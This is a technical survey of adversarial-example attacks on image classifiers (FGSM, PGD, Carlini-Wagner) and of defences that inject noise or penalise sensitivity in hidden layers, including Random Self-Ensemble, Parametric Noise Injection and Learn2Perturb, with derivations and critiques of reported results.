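# Noise injection and neuron-sensitivity penalties in hidden layers as defences against adversarial examples

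## Adversarial examples and hidden activations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. For example, an attacker can change the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly will now mislabel it, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the effect in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choosing, and they made AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, classify a set of unrelated pictures as "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

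Most defences work on the training images, but a smaller group works on the network's hidden layers, which lie between the image and the answer. Some of these methods add noise to the hidden layers during training, either random or computed to do the most harm. Others penalise the neurons whose output changes most when an attacked image replaces the clean one. Both rely on the idea that a small change to the image has to pass through every layer before it can change the answer, so training might stop it on the way. However, some layers contribute more to this than others, and findings differ on which ones matter.

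An activation is the output of a hidden layer, or of one neuron in it, for a given input. Most of these studies use convolutional networks, where "neuron" means one channel of a layer, which is the whole map of responses that a single learned filter produces.

### The bound and the attacks

Every test of a defence needs a limit, called epsilon, on how far the attacker may change the input. For images, epsilon is usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, the common setting is 8 steps out of 255. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, epsilon is much larger, often 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. It has to stay below 0.5 on that scale, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey.

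The cheapest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ (the network's error on the correct label $y$) with respect to each pixel, and then moves every pixel by the full epsilon in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

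Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step the attacker clips the image back into the allowed box, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2016 attack replaces the usual loss with one based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. In its best-known form, it searches for the successful change with the smallest Euclidean length and sets no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) kept the loss but searched with PGD, while *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (Liu,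 Liu and colleagues, 2019) used the Euclidean form. Two figures labelled "C&W" may therefore measure different things.

All of these attacks need gradients, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network. If the network contains random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many noise draws. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights or gradients, and typically builds adversarial examples on another network. These often fool the target network too, but less reliably. Mądry and colleagues ran the same seven-step attack on one defended CIFAR-10 network in three ways. The network's accuracy was 50.0% when the attack had direct access, 64.2% on examples built on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on examples built on a copy without the defence, compared with 87.3% on clean images. A black-box result can therefore make a defence look much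 stronger than it is, depending on which network the examples were built on.

### PGD adversarial training

The defended network in that comparison came from PGD adversarial training, which most later papers use as their baseline and which some of them label PAT. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

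The inner part is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ within the bound that increases the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the result. Each training image starts at a random point within the allowed range around it, PGD moves it for several steps (seven of size 2 for epsilon 8), and the weights then update on the attacked image. With seven steps, every update needs seven extra gradient computations. This is the main practical complaint about the method, and one of the attractions of noise-based alternatives is that they need less computation.

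PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss, but there is empirical evidence that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate maxima with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They concede that gradient methods could still miss an isolated point with much higher loss.

On CIFAR-10 the trained network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 45.8% under 20-step PGD and 46.8% under the Carlini-Wagner loss. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. These figures are from 2017, but the same trade-off applies to every table in this literature, where making a network more robust lowers its clean accuracy. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under a named attack, is also always an upper limit on a network's true robustness, because a stronger attack can lower it.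 Here the one-step FGSM attack gave a figure ten points higher than 20-step PGD.

A network trained on FGSM images at epsilon 8 overfitted to the narrow set of images that this one-step attack produces, and it showed no resistance to PGD.

### How a perturbation travels through the layers

A network is a chain of functions. The input image is $h_0 = x$, the activations of layer $k$ are $h_k = \phi_k(h_{k-1})$, and the final scores are $h_K$. Layers near the input are shallow and layers near the output are deep. Papers also use "top" and "bottom", sometimes in opposite senses, and confusing them reverses the main finding of Liu and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues call the output layer the top layer, while Liu and colleagues use "top-4" for the four layers nearest the input and "bottom-1" for the thirteenth layer, the deepest they perturb.

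Take a toy network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons each. Each layer multiplies by a matrix and then applies a ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Feed it the input (1, 1), and then two altered copies in which each coordinate has moved by 0.1.

| Stage | Clean | Both inputs up 0.1 | One up 0.1, one down 0.1 |
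|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | (1.1, 0.9) |
| After layer 1 | (3, 3) | (3.3, 3.3) | (3.1, 2.9) |
| After layer 2 | (4.5, 4.5) | (4.95, 4.95) | (4.55, 4.45) |

The two changes start at the same size. Layer 1 triples the first and layer 2 multiplies it by 1.5, making it 4.5 times its original size. The second passes through layer 1 unchanged, and layer 2 halves it. An attacker with access to the gradient therefore picks the first.

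A layer's Lipschitz constant $L_k$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch any change in its input. For a matrix followed by a ReLU, it is at most the matrix's largest singular value, which here is 3 for the first matrix and 1.5 for the second. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the whole network can stretch a change by at most the product of these constants. *Parseval Networks* (2017), which proposes a way to keep each layer's constant small, therefore warns of exponential growth with depth. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers with weights. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, before counting the normalisation layers.

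We can infer little about AlexNet's real behaviour from that number. If we keep $W_1$ in the toy network and flip the sign of the two 0.5 entries in $W_2$, the layer constants are still 3 and 1.5 and their product is still 4.5. But every small change to the input now changes the output by exactly 1.5 times as much, because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches. Szegedy and colleagues caution that a large product does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard even with two layers, so it is impractical to compute.

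The same applies to noise injected at a hidden layer during training, which passes only through the later layers. Liu and colleagues bound the noise's effect on the output by a sum with one term per noisy layer. Each term contains the weight matrices that the noise has yet to pass through. They infer that noise in shallow layers has more influence than noise in deep ones. This follows only if the remaining layers amplify the noise on balance. If they shrink it, noise in deep layers has more influence.

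### What noise makes training penalise

Adding noise to a layer has roughly the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss, and a short calculation shows which penalty. Fix one layer with activations $h$ and treat the loss as a function $\ell(h)$, with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$ (the Hessian, which measures curvature). For a small perturbation $r$:

$$\ell(h+r) \approx \ell(h) + g^\top r + \tfrac12\, r^\top H r$$

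Suppose $r$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Averaged over many draws the middle term vanishes, because the noise pushes along the gradient as often as against it. In the last term the products of different coordinates also average to zero, and each squared coordinate averages to $\sigma^2$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h+r)] \approx \ell(h) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

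The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures along all coordinates. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a trace of 40, the noise adds 0.2 to the loss.

The classical version is that of Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, for noise on the inputs. With a squared-error loss, one output $y$ and target $t$, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (y-t)\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

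Bishop's printed formula has a stray factor of one half on the second term, which does not affect his result. This term is awkward because it can be negative, but Bishop showed that it drops out. At the minimum, the network's output equals the average target for each input, up to a correction of order $\sigma^2$, so the factor $y-t$ averages to zero and only the squared first derivatives remain. Training with small noise therefore favours functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes, which is a desirable property in a defence.

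The argument assumes plenty of data, a network flexible enough to reach that minimum, and small noise. It also applies only to the end of training. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) argues against dropping the term in the related case of noise on the weights. Ablations indicate that this noise does penalise the term and that the penalty harms training.

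*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) trains on noisy images for one epoch in every five. For Gaussian noise, it derives the same penalty of half the variance times the trace. Impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with pure black or white, keeps the gradient term because its average is not zero: it pulls bright pixels down and dark ones up. The paper describes the result as a penalty on the gradient, which is not quite accurate, because the term has a sign and training can lower it by making it negative as well as by making the gradient small. The formula also applies to adversarial examples, but the paper's results don't show robustness to them, because its tests use only blur, noise and other common corruptions, and changed image styles.

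Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the calculation to noise in every layer except the last. The main part of the penalty is

$$R = \frac12 \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \sigma_k^2\, \mathrm{Tr}\big(J_k^\top H_L J_k\big)$$

where $L$ now counts the layers, $J_k$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the activations of layer $k$, and $H_L$ is the curvature of the loss at the outputs. When they trained networks on this penalty in place of the noise, test loss followed nearly the same course. They also found that the noise regularises the layers nearest the output most heavily. The formula suggests one reason. $J_k$ contains the weights of every layer after $k$, so the last layer's weights appear in all the terms of the sum and the first layer's weights in only one. This sits comfortably with Liu and colleagues'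 bound, even though the two sound opposed. Noise from a shallow layer travels furthest, and the deep layers are the ones it travels through.

### Worst-case noise, and why random noise is weak

Now let an adversary choose $r$, subject only to a maximum length $\rho$. The best choice points straight along the gradient, and the middle term of the expansion no longer averages away:

$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\rho}\ \ell(h+r) \approx \ell(h) + \rho\,\|g\|_2$$

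The penalty is now the length of the gradient times the size of the noise. Halving the noise halves this penalty but cuts the Gaussian one to a quarter, so the worst-case penalty is larger when the noise is small. If the bound applies to each coordinate of the noise instead of its length, the worst-case noise is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, the FGSM step, and the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

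A single neuron with 1,000 inputs illustrates the gap between adversarial and random noise. If every weight is +0.1 or −0.1 and each input moves by 0.03, movements that all match the signs of the weights shift the neuron's weighted sum by 0.03 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 3. If the signs of the movements are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is 0.03 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.095. The two noise vectors have the same length, but the random one has about 3% of the effect, and half the time it shifts the sum in the opposite direction. In general, the ratio is about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, which is below 2% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

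Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial changes that fooled a small MNIST network every time, while Gaussian noise of about the same size caused errors on 2 to 3% of the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues tested training with random noise as a defence. An undefended MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the distribution, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. The 17.9% figure covers only the one-step attack, but the comparison with random noise is fair because all the networks were tested in the same way.

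In 1,000 dimensions, random noise must be about 32 times as long as an adversarial perturbation for its typical first-order effect on the loss to be as large. To second order, random noise of length $\rho$ raises the loss on average by $\rho^2/2$ times the average curvature over all directions. In a ten-class ReLU classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the curvature at a hidden layer is confined, almost everywhere, to at most nine directions, however many neurons the layer has, so most of the noise falls in directions where the loss is flat to second order.

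All these formulas keep only the leading terms, but the remaining terms are not negligible at the perturbation sizes attackers use. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, in which case the first-order term alone would be nearly accurate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the linear pieces of a ReLU network that a line crosses, and found more of them in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The failure of FGSM training against PGD also suggests that the loss is not close to linear, since networks trained against a linear approximation of the loss remained vulnerable to an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step.

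### Penalising the activations themselves

A sensitivity penalty acts directly on the activations. Training runs the clean image and its attacked copy through the network, measures how much the activations of chosen neurons differ between the two, and adds that difference to the quantity it minimises. In the toy network, the first altered input changes each neuron in layer 1 by 0.3 and the second changes each by 0.1, so the penalty for the first is three times as large. That penalty stays the same with the altered $W_2$, even though the next layer then shrinks the change and the output is barely affected. Unlike the gradient-based penalties, a sensitivity penalty doesn't take account of what later layers do with a change.

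Both approaches have a weakness because their penalties depend on the scale of the activations. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights of layer 1 and halving those of layer 2 leaves the output unchanged for every input. Noise of fixed size added after layer 1 then has less effect because the activations are larger. The penalty for Gaussian noise falls to a quarter, and the penalty for worst-case noise falls to a half. A sensitivity penalty on layer 1 doubles. Training can therefore reduce a noise penalty by scaling activations up, or a sensitivity penalty by scaling them down, without making the network more robust.

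Goodfellow and colleagues found that when they trained networks with unbounded hidden units using hidden-layer noise, the activations became very large, and perturbing the input usually worked better. They never got their best hidden-layer results by perturbing the last hidden layer, and argued that the single linear layer after it lacks the capacity to learn resistance. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had reported instead that adversarial perturbations of the deeper layers seemed significantly more useful than those of the input or the shallow layers. Part of the disagreement is probably because their network used sigmoid units, whose outputs cannot exceed 1. Both groups also judged their results mainly by test error on clean digits, not by accuracy under attack.

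## Random noise with a learned strength at each layer

### Random Self-Ensemble

The simplest way to add random noise to hidden layers is to choose its strength by hand. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, did this by inserting a "noise layer" before every convolution of an image classifier. A noise layer adds independent Gaussian noise to each of its inputs. They used one noise strength for the image and another for all the inner layers, and kept both fixed during training.

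During training, the network gets fresh noise at every weight update. To classify an image, it processes the image several times with new noise each time, adds up the class probabilities and picks the class with the highest total. Accuracy stops improving after about ten passes. The method is named after ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks that vote. Ensembles can improve robustness, but 100 copies of AlexNet would need 24 gigabytes of memory. Adding noise makes a single network act as a slightly different network on each pass, without using extra memory.

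Training minimises the average loss over noise draws, whereas prediction averages the probabilities over draws. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.9 in one pass and 0.5 in another. The losses (the negative logarithms) are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399, while the averaged probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the loss of the averaged probability never exceeds the average loss, so training minimises an upper bound on the ensemble's loss.

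The method needs noise during both training and testing. When Liu, Cheng and colleagues added noise layers to a network trained without them, it classified only about 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. When they trained a network with noise but switched it off for testing, the network did worse than the full method under weaker attacks.

They also derived the usual penalty for small Gaussian noise, half the variance times the trace of the Hessian, and described it as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This description is too strong, because the derivation assumes that the loss is convex, and because the Hessian measures how quickly the slope changes, while the Lipschitz constant bounds the slope itself. Steepness and curvature often go together in a classifier, but a loss that rises steeply in a straight line has no curvature, so the noise does not penalise it, even though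 an attacker could easily exploit it.

On CIFAR-10, an unprotected VGG network (a plain stack of convolutions) had 92% accuracy on clean images and less than 10% under the Carlini-Wagner attack at a fixed level of distortion. Under the same attack, the best earlier defence in the comparison had 48% accuracy and Random Self-Ensemble had 86.1%. The method looks much weaker under PGD, with 40% accuracy in a later comparison that used a different architecture. Liu, Cheng and colleagues say that one purpose of the noise is to make the attacker's gradient misleading, but an attacker can undo part of that effect by averaging the gradient over many noise draws.

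Noise strengths are also hard to tune by hand. With 20 layers and five candidate strengths for each, there are about 95 trillion combinations, which is presumably why all the inner layers share one strength.

### Parametric Noise Injection

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, made the strength of the noise a parameter that the network learns along with its weights. The method, PNI for short, applies to any tensor (array of numbers) in the network, which can be the image, the weights of a layer or its activations. Element $i$ of the tensor at layer $l$ becomes

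$$\tilde v_{l,i} = v_{l,i} + \alpha_l\,\eta_{l,i},\qquad \eta_{l,i}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_l^2)$$

Here $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the tensor's own elements, which the network recomputes on each pass:

$$\sigma_l=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (v_{l,i}-\mu_l)^2}$$

where $\mu_l$ is their mean and $N$ their number. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, the preprint of the same paper, left out the square, which would make $\sigma_l$ zero for every tensor. The coefficient $\alpha_l$ (unrelated to the stride of PGD) is the learned part, and there is one for each layer. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and $\alpha_l$ is 0.25, its starting value, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0125. Its sign makes no difference, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

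Training can weaken noise of a fixed size by scaling up the activations, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed. PNI prevents this by tying the noise to the spread of the tensor. Doubling a layer's weights also doubles the noise on them, so training has to lower $\alpha_l$ to reduce the noise relative to the weights.

Backpropagation treats each noise draw as a constant, so the derivative of $\tilde v_{l,i}$ with respect to $\alpha_l$ is just $\eta_{l,i}$. The chain rule then gives

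$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_l}=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_{l,i}}\;\eta_{l,i}$$

The gradient is positive if the noise in this draw pushed the tensor in directions that raise the loss, and gradient descent then reduces $\alpha_l$. The update uses momentum, as for the weights, but He and colleagues leave out weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, because it would tend to shrink the noise away.

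PNI also needs adversarial training. For each image $x$, PGD produces an attacked copy $\hat x$, and the network minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{ens}} = w_c\,L(x,y)+w_a\,L(\hat x,y),\qquad w_c=w_a=0.5$$

This differs from the PGD adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which uses only the attacked images. The noise is active for both terms and while PGD builds the attacked copy.

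### Why the noise disappears in ordinary training

Without adversarial examples, every $\alpha_l$ shrinks almost to zero. He and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent preferring noise-free weights, which fit the training data more closely. The noise penalty gives a more exact reason. Noise scaled by $\alpha$ has variance $\alpha^2\sigma^2$, so it adds about $\tfrac12\alpha^2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ to the loss, where $H$ is the Hessian at the noise-free tensor. The average gradient for $\alpha$ is the derivative of this penalty:

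$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha}\right]\approx \alpha\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

When the trace is positive, each step of gradient descent shrinks $\alpha$ by a fixed fraction. If $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step without momentum multiplies $\alpha$ by 0.95, so 100 steps reduce it from 0.25 to about 0.0015.

In Random Self-Ensemble, the noise strength is fixed, so the network can reduce the penalty only by becoming less sensitive to noise. If the strength is trainable, the network can reduce the penalty more easily by setting the strength to zero.

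### Three ways of training the same network

He and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with noise on the weights of all its layers. This small residual network has 269,722 parameters and consists of an initial convolution, three stages of six convolutions each, and a final fully connected layer that produces the class scores. The attacks used epsilon 8, and PGD took seven steps. Of the three training schemes, the first was ordinary training. The other two used the mixed loss and differed only in whether the noise was on while PGD built the training attacks.

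| | Ordinary training | Mixed loss, noise off in attacks | Mixed loss, noise on in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned α** | | | |
| First convolution | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.146 |
| Stage 1, convolution 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.081 |
| Stage 1, convolution 2 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| Stage 1, convolution 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.097 |
| Stage 1, convolution 4 | 0.004 | 5.856 | 0.771 |
| Stage 1, convolution 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
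| Stage 1, convolution 6 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Stage 2, all six | 0.001–0.006 | 0.000–0.006 | 0.003–0.033 |
| Stage 3, all six | 0.003–0.009 | 0.000–0.002 | 0.001–0.008 |
| Final layer | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| **Accuracy (%)** | | | |
| Clean | 92.11 | 71.00 | 84.89 |
| FGSM | 14.08 | 26.34 | 54.48 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.00 | 18.11 | 45.94 |

The same network, trained adversarially but without noise, reached 83.84% accuracy on clean images and 39.14% under PGD. PNI therefore improved accuracy by 6.8 points under attack and by about one point on clean images, where most defences reduce it.

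Leaving the noise out of the attacks made training fail. In one layer, $\alpha$ grew to 5.856, so the noise on its weights was almost six times as large as the weights' spread. He and colleagues say the value had not converged and suspect an exploding gradient.

They explain the successful scheme as a balance between too much noise, which damages accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and too little, which has no regularising effect. This explains why a moderate $\alpha$ would be best for the finished network, but not how training finds it, since the update to $\alpha$ depends only on the loss on the clean and attacked images in the current batch.

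The sign of the trace may be part of the answer. PGD moves an image towards a peak of the loss, where the curvature tends to be negative. Noise in a shallow layer acts much like extra noise on the image, so it can move the attacked image off the peak and lower the loss. If this reduction outweighs the increase in loss on clean images, the update that shrinks $\alpha$ in ordinary training will raise it instead. This would also fit the runaway value, because when PGD attacks a noise-free copy of the network, training can weaken the attack by adding noise that the attack never adapts to. This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why only one layer had a runaway value.

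The gain over adversarial training varied with network size. It was 1.4 points for a 32-layer ResNet, 7.7 for a 44-layer one and 3.0 for a ResNet-20 with four times as many channels. Clean accuracy did not always improve, and in the 44-layer network it fell from 85.9% to 84.7%.

He and colleagues also measured the average Euclidean change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to fool the network, where a larger change indicates a more robust network. In the wide ResNet-20, the change was about the same with noise (1.95) as without it (1.97). In a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, noise raised it from 2.39 to 2.62. They ran the attack for only ten gradient iterations at each search step, so more iterations might have found smaller changes.

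### What the learned strengths show

The successful scheme allowed noise in every layer, but only the first five convolutions kept much of it, and most of it was in one of them. The ratio of the noise variance to the weight variance is $\alpha^2$, which was about 2% in the first convolution, 59% in the fifth and 0.0001% in several of the deepest layers.

$\alpha$ measures how much noise training left in a layer. It shrinks fastest where $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is largest, which is where noise does the most damage. A value near zero in a deep layer could therefore mean that the layer is unimportant for the defence or that it is too sensitive to tolerate any noise, so it does not show that robustness depends mainly on the shallow layers.

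The trace also depends on the size of the layer, because it is a sum over all the layer's weights. In the ResNet-20, each convolution in stage 1 has 2,304 weights and most in stage 3 have 36,864, so at equal curvature per weight the deeper layer's trace is sixteen times as large. Larger layers usually have smaller weights, which offsets part of this difference, but some of the apparent preference for shallow layers may only reflect their having fewer weights.

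Depth does not explain the pattern within stage 1 either, where the neighbouring fourth and fifth convolutions are the same size but have coefficients of 0.771 and 0.004. The network can keep working even if the fourth convolution's output is mostly noise, because it sits in a residual block, where a shortcut carries the activations around the convolutions and adds them back afterwards. The other convolutions in the stage have the same kind of shortcut but ended up with much less noise. The fourth convolution also had the runaway value in the failed scheme, which suggests that something about its position matters, but He and colleagues report only one set of coefficients per scheme and no spread across training runs.

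The learned coefficients are a reason to train some networks with noise only in the shallow layers and others with noise only in the deep layers, then compare their robustness, but they can't replace that direct test.

### Noise on weights and noise on activations

He and colleagues tried the noise in several places in the ResNet-20, always with adversarial training. They tested each trained network under PGD with the noise on and again with it off.

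| Where the noise is | Clean, noise on (%) | PGD, noise on (%) | PGD, noise off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (adversarial training only) | – | – | 39.14 |
| Weights | 84.89 | 45.94 | 31.45 |
| Image only | 85.10 | 43.25 | 34.87 |
| Output of each layer | 85.22 | 43.83 | 33.93 |
| Input of each layer, including the image | 84.66 | 43.63 | 33.53 |
| Weights and layer outputs | 85.12 | 43.57 | 33.23 |
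| Weights and layer inputs | 84.33 | 43.80 | 33.30 |

Noise on the weights gave the best result under attack, about two points ahead of noise on the activations. Using both removed that advantage. He and colleagues say they don't fully understand why weight noise works better. They suspect it is more general because each connection gets its own noise, whereas activation noise gives one value to each output.

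If a neuron sums inputs $x_i$ multiplied by noisy weights, the noise in the sum is $\alpha\sum_i \eta_i x_i$, which has a standard deviation of $\alpha\sigma\|x\|_2$. Weight noise is therefore a form of activation noise that grows with the strength of the incoming signal. In a convolution, activation noise is independent at every position, but weight noise is not, because the same noisy filter is applied across the whole image. The resulting errors are correlated across positions and less likely to cancel when later layers combine them.

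In the table, adding noise to the image alone gave 43.25%, surprisingly close to the 43.83% from adding noise to the output of every layer. This suggests that almost all the benefit of activation noise is available without adding noise to the hidden layers.

Switching the noise off at test time in the ResNet-20 left clean accuracy about the same, but robust accuracy fell well below that of plain adversarial training (31.45% against 39.14% for weight noise). The whole gain in this network therefore depends on noise being present during the attack. If training with noise had mainly made the weights themselves more robust, most of the gain should have remained. Robust accuracy fell less in larger networks, and the 56-layer ResNet was slightly more robust than its baseline even with the noise off (41.6% against 40.1%).

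Higher accuracy under attack can mean that the noisy network is harder to fool or that its noise misleads the attacker. He et al. argue that the network is harder to fool. They checked PNI against a list of five warning signs of misleading gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than an iterative one, and found none. They also ran PGD for up to 100 steps on a ResNet-18. Accuracy levelled off at about 40 steps and stayed above that of adversarial training. More steps make an attack stronger, but averaging the gradient over several noise draws at each step would have tested more directly whether the noise was misleading the attacker.

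Noise on the weights also worked better than noise on the activations in their black-box tests. They used ZOO, which estimates the gradient by making small changes to an image and comparing the network's output scores. On 200 test images, it fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 close to 80% of the time. Its success rate fell to 69.6% with noise on the activations, 57.7% with noise on the weights and 50.0% with both. With so few images, the last two figures are too close to rank. Noise in the output scores also makes ZOO's gradient estimates less accurate, so a lower success rate again partly reflects how much the noise disrupts the attack.

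### Learn2Perturb

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, set out to stop the noise from fading during training. Their method adds noise modules to the network, and each module adds Gaussian noise to a layer's activations:

$$\tilde h_l = h_l+\theta_l\cdot\mathcal N(0,1)$$

Jeddi and colleagues give every element of the feature map its own $\theta$, whereas PNI has one coefficient per layer. A module can in principle follow any layer, but in their ResNets they put one at the output of each residual block, before the ReLU, to save parameters and time. Even so, a standard ResNet-20 needs about 86,000 noise parameters, compared with 20 for PNI.

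To keep the noise from vanishing, they add a term to the loss that rewards larger values of $\theta$:

$$L+\gamma\,g(\theta),\qquad g(\theta)=-\frac{\sqrt{\theta}}{\tau}$$

with $\gamma = 10^{-4}$. The derivative of $g$ is $-1/(2\tau\sqrt\theta)$, so the upward push is ten times as strong at $\theta=0.01$ as at $\theta=1$. The divisor $\tau$ grows with the number of epochs as a harmonic series. The printed formula for it divides by zero at its second term, but the intended sum is presumably $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$. A series like this grows slowly: after 330 epochs it reaches about 6.4, so the push weakens but never disappears.

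The network first trains for 20 epochs without noise. After that, two steps alternate until epoch 350:

1. Hold the noise parameters fixed and update the weights to lower the classification loss with the noise switched on.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update the noise parameters, using both the gradient of the classification loss and the push from $g$. Any value that falls below a set minimum goes back up to it.

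The classification loss is the same half-and-half mix of clean and PGD-attacked images as in PNI, and the noise stays on at test time.

To show that the method works as intended, Jeddi and colleagues plotted the average noise parameter during training. It grew and then settled for Learn2Perturb, and fell close to zero for PNI. The two parameters are not directly comparable, because PNI's $\alpha$ is a multiple of the tensor's own spread, while Learn2Perturb's $\theta$ is an absolute size, and training can offset a growing $\theta$ by making the activations larger. The average also doesn't show how unevenly PNI spreads its noise. In the ResNet-20 of He and colleagues, the mean coefficient was 0.064, and one layer accounted for 61% of the total.

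Jeddi and colleagues report a gain of 4 to 7 points under FGSM and PGD. The table gives accuracy under seven-step PGD at epsilon 8 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. The "push only" version updates the noise parameters using only $g$, not the classification loss.

| Network | Adversarial training | PNI | Learn2Perturb, push only | Learn2Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1 (83.8) | 45.9 (84.9) | 50.2 (81.2) | 51.1 (83.6) |
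| ResNet-56 | 40.1 (86.5) | 46.3 (86.8) | 53.3 (82.4) | 54.8 (84.8) |
| ResNet-18 | 43.9 (85.5) | 49.4 (87.2) | 53.3 (82.5) | 56.1 (85.3) |

Learn2Perturb leads PNI by 5.2, 8.5 and 6.7 points on these three networks, but its clean accuracy is one to two points lower. Another table in the preprint lists 54.62% for both Learn2Perturb and a rival method on three networks of different depths. This is probably a copying error, so the ResNet-56 figures above come from the table where Jeddi and colleagues compare their method with adversarial training. The results for adversarial training and PNI on the ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 match those of He and colleagues after rounding and were probably taken from their paper. He and colleagues plotted only about 160 epochs of training, so some of Learn2Perturb's lead could come from its longer schedule.

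The push-only version never adjusts its noise parameters to the data. If they all start from the same value, they stay equal, and every layer gets noise of the same absolute size. Yet on the ResNet-20 this version achieved 11.1 of the 12.0 points of accuracy under attack that Learn2Perturb gained over adversarial training. Learning where to put the noise added the other 0.9 points, along with 2.5 points of clean accuracy. On the ResNet-18 it added 2.7 points under attack, but having more noise still accounted for most of the gain in all three networks.

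The Carlini-Wagner attack can make a noisy network look more robust than it is. It searches for the smallest successful change, so its examples lie just across the decision boundary, where fresh noise can push them back. The attacker can require the wrong class to win by a larger margin, called the confidence. In their tests at a confidence of 0, Learn2Perturb kept 83.6% accuracy and PNI 66.9%, while adversarial training without noise kept none. At a confidence of 5, Learn2Perturb fell to 34.8% and PNI to 0.8%. The same effect may partly explain the 86.1% accuracy that Random Self-Ensemble kept under this attack.

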